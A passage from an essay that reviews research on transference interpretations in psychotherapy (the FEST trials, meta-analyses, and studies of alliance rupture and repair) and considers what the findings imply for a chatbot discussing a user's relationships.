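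Another difficulty is that object relations made no such difference to the patients' own reports of their interpersonal problems. Høglend's group suggests that questionnaires may be less sensitive to change. That is possible, but the clinicians who did the rating were also therapists in the trial. They never rated their own patients for the analysis, and the researchers kept the group assignments from them, but some had listened to session recordings before the later interviews, which the researchers concede may have revealed a few patients' groups. The therapy also aims directly at insight and tolerance for feelings, two of the six scales. A patient who had learned to talk about herself in the way these clinicians value might have scored better without getting on any better with other people.

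Among patients with poor object relations, 11 of the 19 in the comparison group saw a mental health professional during the follow-up years, compared with 7 of the 25 who had heard transference interpretations. Seven in the comparison group took sick leave, compared with three in the interpretation group. The numbers are small, but they are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on anyone's rating of insight.

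The transference interpretations didn't seem to drive patients away either, as Freud might have feared they would. All five patients who left early were in the comparison group, though one withdrew right after random assignment.

### Interpreting when the alliance is weak

In 2011 Høglend's group examined whether the alliance changed the effect of transference work in the same patients. A good alliance predicted a good outcome in both groups. But according to Høglend's 2014 review, transference work helped most when patients had poor object relations and a weak alliance, and had a negative effect when they had mature relationships and a strong alliance. Hersoug, Ulberg and Høglend, in an overview of the trial, call this the direct opposite of mainstream clinical theory.

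Hanne-Sofie Johnsen Dahl, who worked on the trial, gives a slightly different account in *Psykoterapiforskning*, a Norwegian summary from 2015. Dahl writes that patients with poor relationships benefited whether the alliance was good or bad, while those with mature relationships benefited only when it was weak. Both accounts can be true if the benefit for patients with poor relationships shrank as the alliance improved but didn't disappear.

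| Patient's history of relationships | Weak alliance | Strong alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Largest benefit from transference work | Smaller benefit |
| Mature | Some benefit | Less improvement than without it |

If the 2011 result is right, a therapist who follows the usual advice to wait for a strong alliance will withhold transference interpretations from the patients who need them most and give them to patients who would do better without them. Høglend's explanation, which resembles Kernberg's, is that people who expect to be let down have trouble trusting a therapist, and a careful conversation about that trouble can show them that this relationship is different. When therapy is going well with a patient who gets on with people, the same conversation can be awkward or seem self-indulgent.

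In one awkward exchange from the trial, a therapist remarked that someone had disturbed the session that day, said that this would have been irritating in the patient's place, and asked how the patient had felt. "Nothing at all," the patient answered, and added that it didn't happen very often. This patient had mature object relations and was unchanged after treatment. The exchange proves little, since it is a single excerpt that Høglend and colleagues selected.

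The 2011 result calls for caution. Splitting 100 patients by treatment, object relations and alliance leaves only about ten in some groups, and Høglend himself calls such findings preliminary until someone repeats them with more patients. The alliance forms only after therapy begins, so the transference work may have affected which patients had a weak one. *Contribution of the therapeutic bond, therapist interventions and their interaction to outcome* reports the reverse pattern from a smaller, non-randomized analysis, in which transference work combined with a weak alliance was associated with less improvement.

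For the woman writing about Maya, the FEST result would suggest that the chatbot has little reason to bring up her feelings about it if she has some solid friendships and gets on well with it. It would have more reason to ask what went wrong between them if she has a long history of broken relationships and her replies have turned curt. But the FEST team judged patients' relationships from a two-hour interview, which the chatbot hasn't done with her.

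### Women, men and bored therapists

Høglend's group later found that women gained more from transference interpretations than men did. The benefit was largest among the 22 women with poor object relations. *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* (2018) reports that six of the eleven who received transference interpretations recovered, compared with none of the eleven who didn't. Siegel, Binder and colleagues also describe a large benefit for these women in *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (2020), and a slight negative effect for men with mature relationships. Dahl explains that the men didn't get worse, but would probably have improved more without the transference work.

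Six recoveries against none is a striking result for such small groups. However, the researchers hadn't listed sex as a moderator in advance, and they reached these 22 women by dividing the sample twice. I would not base a rule for chatbots on this result.

The 2018 article also compares two of the women, whom it calls Anne and Jayne, who heard transference interpretations from the same male therapist. Both had poor object relations and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. Three years after treatment, Anne's score on the functioning scales had risen from 62.8 to 75.9, and Jayne's from 60.6 to 68.3. A score of 71 marks normal functioning. Anne was more motivated at the start and more open in the sessions. Jayne was evasive, and the therapist had more negative feelings and made more controlling remarks with her.

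The therapists' feelings mattered in the whole sample too. After each session they filled in a checklist of 58 feelings, which produced about 3,200 forms. Dahl, Høglend and colleagues (2016), in *Does Therapists' Disengaged Feelings Influence the Effect of Transference Work?*, found that when therapists felt even slightly disengaged, transference work had worse long-term effects. The link was substantial for patients with poor object relations, who stood to gain most from talking about the relationship with their therapist, and small for the others.

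The therapists' feelings weren't assigned at random, and a therapist may lose interest because a treatment is failing. If disengagement does cause the harm, chatbots pose an odd problem, because a chatbot can't fill in the checklist but a user may well decide that it doesn't care about her, especially when it asks about their relationship in a stock phrase.

### The same test with depressed teenagers

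Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, repeated the experiment with 16- to 18-year-olds who had major depression. Twelve therapists offered them 28 weekly sessions, and the patients attended about 18 on average. The researchers wanted 100 patients but ran short of time and money, so they analysed 69, of whom 39 were in the group with transference work and 30 in the group without it.

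The main outcome was again the clinicians' rating of functioning, and again the groups didn't differ significantly during treatment or in the following year. But from week 12 to the one-year follow-up, depression scores improved faster in the transference group, by about 0.9 points every ten weeks, on both the Beck Depression Inventory, which patients fill in, and a scale that clinicians score.

Ulberg and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each group's scores, meeting at week 12, so that each group could improve at one rate before that week and at another after it. They chose week 12 after looking at a plot of the scores. Choosing the point where the groups' scores seem to diverge makes it easier to find a significant difference after it.

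The scores themselves suggest that the groups parted later than that:

| Average depression score | With transference work | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Beck inventory, week 12 | 21.7 | 20.4 |
| Beck inventory, end of treatment | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Beck inventory, one year later | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Clinicians' scale, week 12 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Clinicians' scale, end of treatment | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Clinicians' scale, one year later | 7.1 | 12.3 |

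Most of the gap opened in the year after treatment, and only 64% of the patients attended the one-year evaluation. Ulberg and colleagues found no pattern in who was missing, but the missing teenagers in one group may still have been doing worse than those in the other.

FEST and FEST-IT found benefits on different measures, so FEST-IT doesn't really confirm FEST. In FEST, transference work benefited some of the adults on clinicians' ratings of functioning, but not on the patients' questionnaires. In FEST-IT, it benefited teenagers on depression scores, including a questionnaire, but not on ratings of functioning. A later analysis of FEST-IT is the one point of agreement. It found that teenagers with more signs of personality disorder gained more from transference work.

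### What the teenagers' therapists actually said

Johansen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Transference interventions in psychodynamic psychotherapy for adolescent depression*, used recordings from FEST-IT to code 20 randomly chosen sessions and follow two patients with good outcomes through treatment. The therapists mostly asked open questions, such as what the patient thought about coming to therapy. They rarely gave interpretations in the strict sense, which link the patient's feelings about the therapist to a conflict or recurring pattern. By Hill's definition, much of what FEST-IT tested was therefore closer to a probe for insight than to an interpretation.

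One of the rare interpretations came in the twelfth session with Betty, an 18-year-old caught between her quarrelling parents. She had forgotten an appointment. The therapist wondered whether she had needed distance, as she did from her parents, and then whether she had been a bit angry with the therapist. Betty said no, she had just been very sad. The therapist didn't insist on the anger and asked whether she had felt alone after the previous session. Betty said it had been a difficult day, and went on to talk about her parents and her wish to move out.

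Anna, who was 16, had missed several sessions. When her therapist asked what she imagined the therapist had thought about this, she guessed "a typically lazy teenager", then disappointment, and then suggested that perhaps she was disappointed in herself. She reached that idea without the therapist suggesting it, as Winnicott would have wanted. But Johansen and colleagues chose both patients because they recovered, so we can't tell from the excerpts how often such questions fail.

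The recordings also don't show what the patients thought of the questions. In an earlier interview study by Løvgren and colleagues (2019), described by Ulberg and colleagues, teenagers from both groups said that a trusting relationship with a supportive therapist had helped them.

### Interpretive against supportive therapy

Other trials compare whole therapies. William Piper's group in Canada (1998) randomly assigned outpatients to short-term interpretive therapy, in which the therapist keeps up some pressure and explores conflicts, or to supportive therapy, which offers more praise and practical problem solving. The two worked about equally well on average. Patients with more mature object relations did better than others in interpretive therapy, but this maturity made little difference in supportive therapy. In a later trial of group therapy for complicated grief (2001), patients with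 mature relationships improved more in interpretive therapy, and those with poor relationships improved more in supportive therapy.

The two trials made different comparisons, which may explain why this result looks like the reverse of FEST's. In Piper's trial, only the patients in supportive therapy received encouragement. In FEST, both groups heard interpretations and neither received advice or reassurance. A person with a history of bad relationships might need support more than interpretation, but still benefit from talking about the therapist if the therapy is interpretive. If so, Piper's results are probably a better guide than Høglend's for a chatbot that can offer encouragement.

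Trials with borderline patients have had mixed results. Høglend's review describes one with 90 patients, in which Kernberg's transference-focused therapy did no better on the main outcomes than supportive therapy or dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing emotions. It did improve patients' ability to think about their own and other people's states of mind. In another trial, with 134 patients, mentalization-based treatment improved both symptoms and relationships more than a supportive, problem-solving therapy did. Therapists using mentalization-based treatment explore what is happening between them and the patient in the moment, but make little use of interpretations about recurring patterns. None of the researchers reported how often therapists made transference interventions, so it is hard to know how much interpretation contributed to the results.

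### Amount and moment

An earlier study by Høglend's group is the best evidence on how many transference interpretations are too many. It compared 43 patients whose therapists made either about one or about six per session, and the patients who heard fewer did considerably better in the long run. This supports the advice to make few transference interpretations, but Høglend and colleagues call the study quasi-experimental, so it is weaker evidence than FEST.

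These trials randomized whether patients would receive transference interpretations over a whole treatment, but therapists decided when to give each one. At one to three per session, a FEST patient who attended 34 sessions heard between 34 and 102 interpretations. Høglend and colleagues compared such patients with others who heard almost none, so they couldn't tell which interpretations helped, which did harm and which the patient ignored.

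The therapists had also spent years learning when to speak. They could hold back when a patient looked fragile and try again the next week. Any benefit in FEST therefore comes from both the interpretations and the therapists' judgement about when to make them. In his 2014 review, Høglend writes that timing is hard to judge but a patient's response to an intervention may depend on it. A chatbot could easily copy the rate of one to three interpretations per session without that judgement.

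## Studies that count interpretations and follow patients to the end of treatment

Trials like FEST are rare because they take years of preparation. It is much easier to record ordinary therapy, count the interpretations and see how the patients are doing at the end. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues searched for such studies published between 1970 and May 2021 and included 18, with 1,011 patients and about 316 therapists.

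The studies differed too much for the reviewers to average the results, so they scored each reported effect as positive, neutral or negative for interpretation.

| When researchers measured the outcome | Studies | Patients | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the session | 6 | 88 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After sessions | 4 | 288 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| At the end of treatment | 12 | 866 | 9 | 19 | 3 |

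Outcomes measured during the session include whether the patient disclosed a feeling or showed some insight. Measures taken after sessions mostly concern the alliance, and those taken at the end of treatment concern symptoms and functioning. Because these outcomes differ, the tallies can't really support the quick reading that interpretations help in the short run and the benefit then fades.

### What the tallies hide

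Each reported effect counts as one vote, regardless of how many patients the study had. Nine of the ten positive scores for effects during the session come from two studies with a total of 28 patients, and all four negative scores come from one study with 24. At the end of treatment, one study of older adults with depression accounts for seven of the nineteen neutral scores. In one study of outcomes after sessions, the researchers reported only their significant correlations, so the reviewers had to assume that three others existed and were neutral.

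The scores also don't account for how precise each result is. One study of eight patients found a correlation of 0.55 between interpretation and improvement in how the patients saw themselves. That counts as positive, although a correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. Another study, of 34 anxious patients, received two positive scores. One was based on the patients rating interpretation as the most helpful thing their therapists did, which doesn't measure whether they recovered.

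Counting each study once makes the results for interpretation look better. Of the twelve studies that followed patients to the end of treatment, seven found at least one positive effect, three found at least one negative effect and two found neither.

Two months after the review appeared, the same team did publish an average. *Is the Use of Interpretations Associated With Treatment Outcome?* (Zilcha-Mano, Keefe and colleagues, 2023) combined 16 effect sizes from 897 patients. The average correlation was −0.23, so patients who heard more interpretation tended to end up with fewer symptoms. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two patients at random, the one who heard more interpretation will have done better about 57% of the time.

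Simply Psychology's *Association Between Interpretations and Psychotherapy Outcome* gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.11. The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The team included more studies than the earlier review partly because it accepted measures of general psychodynamic technique, which that review had excluded. A therapist could score highly on some of these measures by exploring feelings without interpreting them.

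The average may therefore reflect a style of therapy more than the effect of interpretations. *Does technique matter?* (2024) pooled 13 studies of therapists' techniques across different schools of therapy and found a correlation of 0.19 with good outcomes. That is close enough to 0.23 that interpretation doesn't stand out from the other things an active therapist does.

### More transference interpretations, worse results

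Early studies had encouraged therapists to interpret often. In 1976 the psychotherapist David Malan reported that patients did better when their therapists more often linked feelings about the therapist to feelings about a parent. But in *Therapist Interpretation, Patient–Therapist Interpersonal Process, and Outcome in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, Schut, Castonguay and colleagues (2005) point out that Malan's raters knew how each patient had fared and worked from notes that the therapists had written from memory.

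Piper's group used recorded sessions instead. In their 1991 study, judges coded the therapy of 64 patients and calculated the proportion of each therapist's interventions that were transference interpretations. A higher proportion was associated with a weaker alliance, with correlations of −0.21 for the patients' ratings and about −0.33 for the therapists'. It was also associated with worse results on one of four outcome measures, symptoms and dysfunction (a correlation of 0.34). When the researchers divided the patients by quality of object relations, the link with poor outcomes appeared only among those with mature relationships.

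Ogrodniczuk, Piper and colleagues (1999), in *Transference interpretations in short-term dynamic psychotherapy*, tried to replicate this with 40 patients who had 20 sessions each. Patients who heard more transference interpretations again rated the alliance lower and had worse outcomes, but this time it was patients with poor object relations who responded badly.

Mary Beth Connolly's group found something similar in the same year. Judges coded three early sessions from each of 29 patients. The percentage of transference interpretations didn't predict symptoms across all the patients, but high percentages were associated with poor outcomes among those whose relationships were poor to begin with.

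These are the patients who benefited from transference interpretations in FEST. The dose may explain part of the contradiction, since the FEST therapists kept to a low or moderate number of interpretations.

Schut and colleagues' own study is more relevant to the remark that the woman cancels before Maya can turn her down. They studied 14 patients with avoidant personality disorder, whose fear of rejection makes them withdraw from other people. Judges coded one early session from each patient's year of therapy. The therapists took about 189 turns per session, and about 25 of those were interpretations. Only about two of the interpretations concerned the therapist, so the study mainly covers interpretations about life outside the therapy. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* nevertheless lists it among the eight studies it treats as evidence against frequent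 transference interpretations.

The number of interpretations didn't predict any outcome, but their share of the therapist's turns did. When that share was larger, patients tended to finish treatment with more avoidant symptoms (a correlation of 0.62, after allowing for their symptoms at the start) and lower ratings of general functioning (−0.50).

The average share was 14%, or about one turn in seven. A chatbot can reach that without seeming pushy, because a short chat may contain only seven replies, and one interpretation would be enough. If the woman gets three replies about Maya and one is an interpretation, the share is 33%. There is no good reason to treat 14% as a limit, since a therapist's "mm-hm" counts as a turn and a chatbot's reply may run to three paragraphs. But a rule that allows one or two interpretations per conversation would permit a much higher share in a short chat than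 in a long one.

The results are also fragile. Schut and colleagues report 50 correlations between what happened in the session and how patients fared, and they accepted a 10% chance of a false positive on each. If none of the correlations were real, about five would still be expected to reach significance by chance. Eight did, and two of those were the opposite of what they predicted, with patients whose therapists were warmer just before interpreting ending up more anxious and more depressed.

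### When therapists interpret because therapy is going badly

In 1999 Piper's group reviewed sessions with patients who had dropped out of therapy, and Schut and colleagues describe the pattern the group found. The patient complained about the sessions and about the therapist's habit of returning to painful feelings. The therapist responded with a transference interpretation. When the patient disagreed or went silent, the therapist interpreted again. They ended up arguing, and the therapist sometimes became sarcastic or condescending. At the end the therapist encouraged the patient to continue, and the patient agreed to come back but never did.

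The interpretations in this story may well have made things worse, but the patient was unhappy before the first one. A researcher who only counts interpretations and dropouts would find that they are correlated, but couldn't tell whether the interpretations or the unhappiness came first.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose therapy is going well for half of 100 patients. Suppose also that hearing many interpretations helps every patient by two points on some scale of improvement, but that therapists interpret mostly when they are worried.

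| How therapy is going | Patients who hear few interpretations | Patients who hear many |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 40 patients, who improve by 20 points | 10 patients, who improve by 22 |
| Badly | 10 patients, who improve by 8 points | 40 patients, who improve by 10 |
| Average | 17.6 points | 12.4 points |

Patients who hear many interpretations improve by 5.2 points less on average than other patients, even though the interpretations help every one of them. A company that searched its chat logs would face the same problem. If its chatbot interprets mainly when users are upset, the users who hear the most interpretations will probably be doing worse than the others, whether or not the interpretations help.

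Some evidence suggests that real therapists behave like the ones in the example. In Schut and colleagues' study, therapists who interpreted more also had more hostile exchanges with their patients just before they interpreted. The correlations were about 0.6 for both therapists' and patients' hostile remarks. But such remarks were very rare (only 0.2% of what patients said just before an interpretation was hostile), so these correlations depend on a handful of sentences.

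Adjusting for symptoms at the start of treatment doesn't solve the problem, because therapy can start to go wrong later, for example in the third session. A weak alliance is an ambiguous warning sign too, because a patient who isn't getting better may trust the therapist less for that reason. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a pilot trial of training for therapists, cites evidence that alliance and symptom relief predict each other early in treatment.

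The bias can also favour interpretation. If therapists save their interpretations for curious, cooperative patients who would have recovered anyway, the average correlation of −0.23 exaggerates the benefit.

Levy and colleagues tried to account for such differences in a 2015 study of 76 patients treated by doctoral students at a university clinic. They adjusted statistically for each patient's initial symptoms, personality disorder, insight, object relations and alliance. Patients who had heard more interpretation in early sessions were still more likely to improve reliably. Neither the alliance nor object relations changed the size of the benefit, which counts against the view that therapists must wait for a strong alliance. But the researchers could only adjust for what they had measured, and a therapist may notice things about a patient that questionnaires don't cover.

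### Comparing patients and comparing weeks

Nearly all these studies compare patients with one another, testing whether those who heard a lot of interpretation did better than those who heard little. A chatbot would instead need evidence on whether a particular user does better after conversations in which she hears more interpretation than she usually does.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Here are two invented patients over three sessions each:

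| Patient | Interpretations in each session | Wellbeing a week after each session |
|---|---|---|
| Anita | 1, 2, 3 | 60, 62, 64 |
| Beth | 4, 5, 6 | 30, 32, 34 |

Beth hears more interpretations than Anita and feels much worse. Yet both feel better after the sessions in which they heard more. To separate the two patterns, researchers can split the number of interpretations in a session into the patient's own average and the difference from that average:

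wellbeing next week = constant + B × (her average) + W × (this session − her average)

In the example, the effect between patients (B) is −10 and the effect within a patient (W) is +2. A study that codes only one session per patient can't estimate W. Schut and colleagues coded only one per patient because coding a session turn by turn takes so much work.

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that this distinction might explain why studies disagree about patients with severe interpersonal problems. Perhaps such patients do best with a low or moderate amount of interpretation overall, but also benefit when the amount gradually rises. That would fit both the studies that warn against high doses and the advice to build up slowly. This is only a conjecture, and just before spelling it out, they describe the two effects with the signs reversed.

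Comparing a patient with herself controls for anything about her that stays the same, such as her childhood or general distrust of people, but not for what changes from week to week. Anita and Beth might be getting better for some other reason while their therapists grow more confident and interpret more, and the table would look the same. Researchers therefore have to adjust for the trend over time and for how the patient was doing before each session.

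Recent studies have used this approach for other parts of therapy. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, from 2025, followed cognitive behavioural therapy from session to session. It found some links between patients' behaviour towards the therapist in one session and the session that followed, but none lasted over four sessions. If interpretations work similarly, a study that assesses patients a month later could miss an effect present the following week.

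*Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (2026) followed pairs of Filipino clients and therapists. A therapist's feeling that the alliance was stronger than usual didn't predict how the client would judge things next time. Neither study measured interpretations. But a therapist who waits until the relationship feels strong to offer an interpretation is relying on a feeling the client may not share, and a chatbot that estimates the alliance from friendly messages could make the same mistake.

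### Whether the interpretation was right

Most of these studies count accurate and mistaken interpretations alike. According to Simply Psychology, only one of the sixteen studies in the meta-analysis (6.3%) measured accuracy.

Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can look up the true reason why someone cancels on her friends. Researchers instead compare what the therapist said with an account of the patient that other people wrote. Paul Crits-Christoph's group did this in 1988 with 43 patients and 28 therapists, using a method called the core conflictual relationship theme. It works roughly like this:

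1. Judges read the stories that a patient tells about other people in early sessions.
2. In each story, they look for what the patient wanted, how the other person responded or seemed likely to respond, and how the patient reacted to that.
3. They write down the wish, the response and the reaction that come up most often.
4. Judges then rate how closely the therapist's interpretations match each part of this account.

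For the woman who cancelled on Maya, the account might look like this:

| Part of the theme | What judges might write | Does the remark about cancelling cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her wish | To be close to her friends and matter to them | No |
| The response she expects from others | They lose interest or turn her down | Yes |
| Her own reaction | She cancels | Yes |

Patients improved more when their therapists' interpretations matched the patient's wish and the other person's response. The correlation with improvement was 0.44, nearly twice the average correlation for the amount of interpretation. Matching the patient's own reaction had almost no correlation with improvement (0.07). With only 43 patients, both figures are uncertain, and the true values could be closer together.

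If the difference is real, half of the remark about Maya covers the part that matters least, because the woman already knows that she cancels. A better version might be "You wanted to see her, and two days without an answer felt like being told she didn't want to see you."

A correlation between accurate interpretations and better outcomes doesn't show that accuracy caused the improvement either. Patients who tell clear stories about other people make the pattern easier for therapists and judges to spot, and these patients may also recover more easily. Therapists who interpret accurately may also be better at the rest of therapy.

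George Silberschatz's group avoided some of this in 1986 by comparing interpretations given to the same patient. Judges rated how well each interpretation fitted clinicians' written account of the patient's unconscious plan, as control-mastery theory uses the term. The group then examined whether the patient spoke with more feeling and self-exploration afterwards, adjusting for how the patient had spoken before.

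All three patients talked more deeply after interpretations that fitted the plan. The correlation between fit and depth was 0.54 for the patient who had an excellent outcome, 0.28 for the one who did moderately well and 0.25 for the one who did poorly. In two of the three cases, it made no detectable difference whether the interpretation was about the therapist. Three patients are far too few to show that the fit caused the good outcome, and a patient can talk more deeply for a few minutes without recovering.

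In both studies, "accurate" means only that an interpretation agrees with trained judges' account of the same patient. The judges could share a mistake, especially if they share a theory, but they did not write their account to justify a particular interpretation. When a language model checks its interpretation against its own summary of the user, the check is not independent, because the same wrong idea about the user could shape both.

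None of this justifies a false interpretation, even a well-timed one. The message about Maya may be a perfect opening, but if the woman cancelled because she was short of money, the remark about rejection is still wrong. Accuracy is also a reason for the chatbot to wait, apart from the alliance. It has a record that she wanted to see more of her friends and that she cancelled, but no record of what she thought Maya's silence meant, and it could ask her.

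## What happens in the minutes after an interpretation

If the chatbot tells the woman that she cancels before Maya can turn her down, it has to write its next message as soon as she replies, and her reply is the only new evidence it has of whether the remark helped. Several research groups have studied such replies turn by turn in recorded therapy.

### Counting what comes next

The usual method is lag sequential analysis. Coders assign every turn in a transcript to a category, such as question or interpretation for the therapist, and fact or emotion for the patient. Researchers then count how often each kind of patient turn follows an interpretation and compare that with how often it would do so by chance. They can do this for the patient's next turn (lag 1), the one after it (lag 2) and so on.

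Suppose a patient expresses emotion in 20% of her turns and her therapist makes 50 interpretations. By chance, about 10 of them would be followed by emotion. If 18 are, a simple version of the test gives

z = (18 − 10) / √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

A z above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Milbrath's group (1999) applied this method to the fourth sessions of 20 women in therapy for grief. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues report that after a defence interpretation, patients disclosed emotion more often than chance in each of the next three turns (z = 8.3, 5.0 and 3.3). They also made more connections between different topics and themselves, and reported fewer plain facts. After a transference interpretation, they made more connections for five turns in a row.

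These values are large, but "more than chance" here means more than after the therapist's other remarks. Palmieri and colleagues, who review 22 studies that used the same coding scale, note that questions and clarifications in these sessions tended to draw out facts, as when a patient is asked when the funeral was and gives a date. Interpretations may seem effective partly because they don't ask for facts, and a good reflection might do as well. The test also treats every turn as independent, although hundreds of turns came from the same 20 women.

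Patients have a fairly favourable opinion of interpretations. In 1988 Hill's group had eight women review recordings of their sessions and rate how helpful each of the therapist's remarks had been. The women rated interpretations second, after remarks in which therapists disclosed something about themselves, while the therapists rated interpretations first.

Drapeau's group (2008) coded the first session of 32 patients and found no such benefit for defences, whose maturity didn't reliably change after an interpretation. That isn't very surprising, since defences are habits and the researchers were looking for a change within minutes. Hersoug's group studied 39 patients and found that a higher proportion of interpretations was associated with less use of harmful defences, such as acting out, by the end of treatment.

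The most worrying result comes from Locati's group (2019), who studied the first three sessions of 24 patients. Signs of strain in the alliance occurred with defence interpretations more often than expected by chance (5.2 on a scale similar to a z-score), and much more often with transference interpretations (9.6). Signs of good collaboration occurred about as often as expected by chance.

The coding could explain part of this. These groups use the Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale, which counts even a question about how the patient feels towards the therapist as a transference interpretation. If a patient goes quiet and the therapist asks "Did I upset you?", the question counts as a transference interpretation even though the strain came first. In another study by Locati's group, with 45 patients, advice and explanations of how therapy works were also associated with ruptures, and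 the therapists' inexperience seemed to account for the link.

Milbrath and Locati may also have coded the same kind of reply differently. A patient who says "It makes me furious when you say that" both discloses an emotion and confronts the therapist.

For the message about Maya, the most useful comparison is between interpreting and asking. Hill's group (2020) compared interpretations with probes for insight in 18 sessions with one middle-aged man, who saw three trainee therapists. After the researchers adjusted for how he had been talking just before, he gained about as much insight from a probe as from an interpretation. He became somewhat more collaborative after probes than after interpretations, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

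He was only one client, and the researchers chose the sessions in which his therapists thought he had gained the most insight, so they probably saw few failures of either kind. But if the two work about equally well, the chatbot has a good reason to ask what happened to the woman's wish to go, because a question does less damage if the chatbot's theory about her is wrong.

### When the alliance is already weak

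Bond, Banon and Grenier (1998) tested whether the therapeutic alliance changes how patients respond to interpretations. They coded long-term therapy with five women, four of whom had borderline personality disorder. Early transference interpretations were associated with deterioration when the alliance was weak and with better therapeutic work when it was solid. Defence interpretations were associated with better work whether the alliance was weak or solid.

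This fits the usual advice about waiting but is the opposite of the FEST result, in which transference work helped most when the alliance was weak. Five patients are too few to settle the question, however many turns each contributes. In the group's next study, of seven patients, early transference interpretations were associated with more defensiveness even when the alliance was strong, unless the therapist combined them with other kinds of remark.

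Both results could be right, because a patient may bristle for ten minutes and still be better off a year later. But the woman has no appointment next week, so those ten minutes matter more for a chatbot than for a therapist.

The finding that defence interpretations help either way is also shaky. Palmieri and colleagues describe several small studies that bear on it:

| Study | Patients | What the researchers found |
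|---|---|---|
| Petraglia's group | 36 | Therapists made more defence interpretations, and deeper ones, in sessions with a weak alliance |
| Terraz's group | 20 | Unbroken runs of interpretations went with a lastingly weak alliance; interpretations mixed with reflections and support went with a strong or improving one |
| Despland's group | 12 | Patients whose alliance was strong from the start had heard more interpretive remarks in the first session |

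Like the outcome studies, these studies can't show which came first. In *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko attribute this problem to how therapists and clients keep adjusting to each other, even while one of them is speaking.

It's also unclear whether a good relationship in one session makes people more open in the next. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used a language model to rate 119,233 utterances from therapy with 37 clients. Clients disclosed slightly more right after an empathic remark or an exploratory question, but rapport in the previous session had no detectable association with how much they disclosed. The study doesn't cover interpretations in Hill's sense, because it uses the term for remarks that show the therapist has understood. But it suggests that the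 woman's last few messages may be a better guide to her readiness than three weeks of friendliness.

### Why agreement can hide a rupture

Confrontation ruptures are easy to recognise in text because they usually take the form of a complaint, a flat refusal or sarcasm, but withdrawal ruptures can be mistaken for politeness.

Some researchers look for ruptures by checking whether the patient's alliance ratings drop from one session to the next. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, warn that this method can miss withdrawals, as well as ruptures that therapist and patient repair within the session.

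Politeness can be a misleading sign of a good alliance. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read Chinese text-counselling sessions and predict how the client would rate the alliance. One client arrived ten minutes late after falling asleep, apologised, and thanked the counsellor for waiting. The model treated this as a sign of mutual respect and predicted 4.25 out of 5 for the bond, but the client rated it 1.25. Another client said early on that counselling had helped, then drifted into replies like "I guess so". The model predicted 4 for agreement on tasks, but the client rated it 1.

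The human counsellors weren't good at judging the bond either. Their ratings correlated at only 0.22 with their clients' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the model's.

People may agree with an interpretation to be polite, to close the subject, or because they assume the therapist or chatbot knows better.

But a patient can give a lukewarm answer without withdrawing. *Exploring Typologies of Immediacy Events in Psychodynamic Therapy* includes an exchange with a depressed young man who had missed a session. His therapist suggested that his wish to forget things might be connected with how much they had talked about in their first meetings. "Yes maybe," he said. When the therapist pointed out that he had gone out drinking and then missed his appointment, he said it was probably connected and began to explain how. From "Yes maybe" alone, the coders couldn't have told whether he was considering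 the idea or putting up with it.

### Repair

Therapists describe repair in different ways, but the steps are usually close to these:

1. Notice the change, such as a curt reply or a complaint, and stop pursuing the interpretation.
2. Ask about the change, and make it easy for the person to criticise you.
3. Accept a fair share of the responsibility.
4. Explain what you were trying to do, or do something else that the person would find more useful.
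5. Go back to the original subject only if the person wants to.

If a user replies with a cold "if you say so", the chatbot could write, "I think I jumped to an explanation there. Would you rather talk about what to say to Maya?" In the story about the clock, the therapist also linked the patient's hurt to her parents. That link is another interpretation, so it is a risky way to finish repairing a rupture that an interpretation caused.

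Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose that therapists judge at the first interview how a patient tends to handle strains in relationships. Depending on that judgment, repair would be the main treatment, an addition to another treatment, or left out. They say the proposal still needs testing.

Two meta-analyses have examined whether repairing ruptures in the therapeutic alliance is associated with better outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* describes both, and Babl and colleagues have since published a meta-analysis of ruptures themselves.

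| What researchers related to outcome | Studies | Patients | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (Safran's group) | 3 | 148 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Repair (Eubanks's group) | 11 | 1,314 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Ruptures (Babl and colleagues) | 4 | 301 | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.13 |

The correlations between repair and improvement don't show that repair causes the improvement. According to *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a meta-analysis of 295 studies found a correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and outcome. Repair predicts outcome about as well as the alliance in general does, so a successful repair may mostly show that the relationship was already good enough to survive a strain.

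The figures also don't show that a rupture followed by a repair is better than no rupture, so they are no reason for a chatbot to provoke people. The figure for ruptures combines mixed results. In one of the four studies, of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, more ruptures in session 15 were associated with worse borderline symptoms but better social functioning.

### Pressing the explanation harder

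Therapists sometimes worsen a strained alliance instead of repairing it. In 1996 Louis Castonguay and colleagues studied 30 depressed clients in cognitive therapy and found that clients tended to improve less when their therapists focused more on how distorted thoughts were causing the depression. The researchers then looked at sessions with a poor alliance and found that when clients doubted this explanation or disliked the exercises, therapists often tried harder to persuade them or treated the doubt as another distorted thought.

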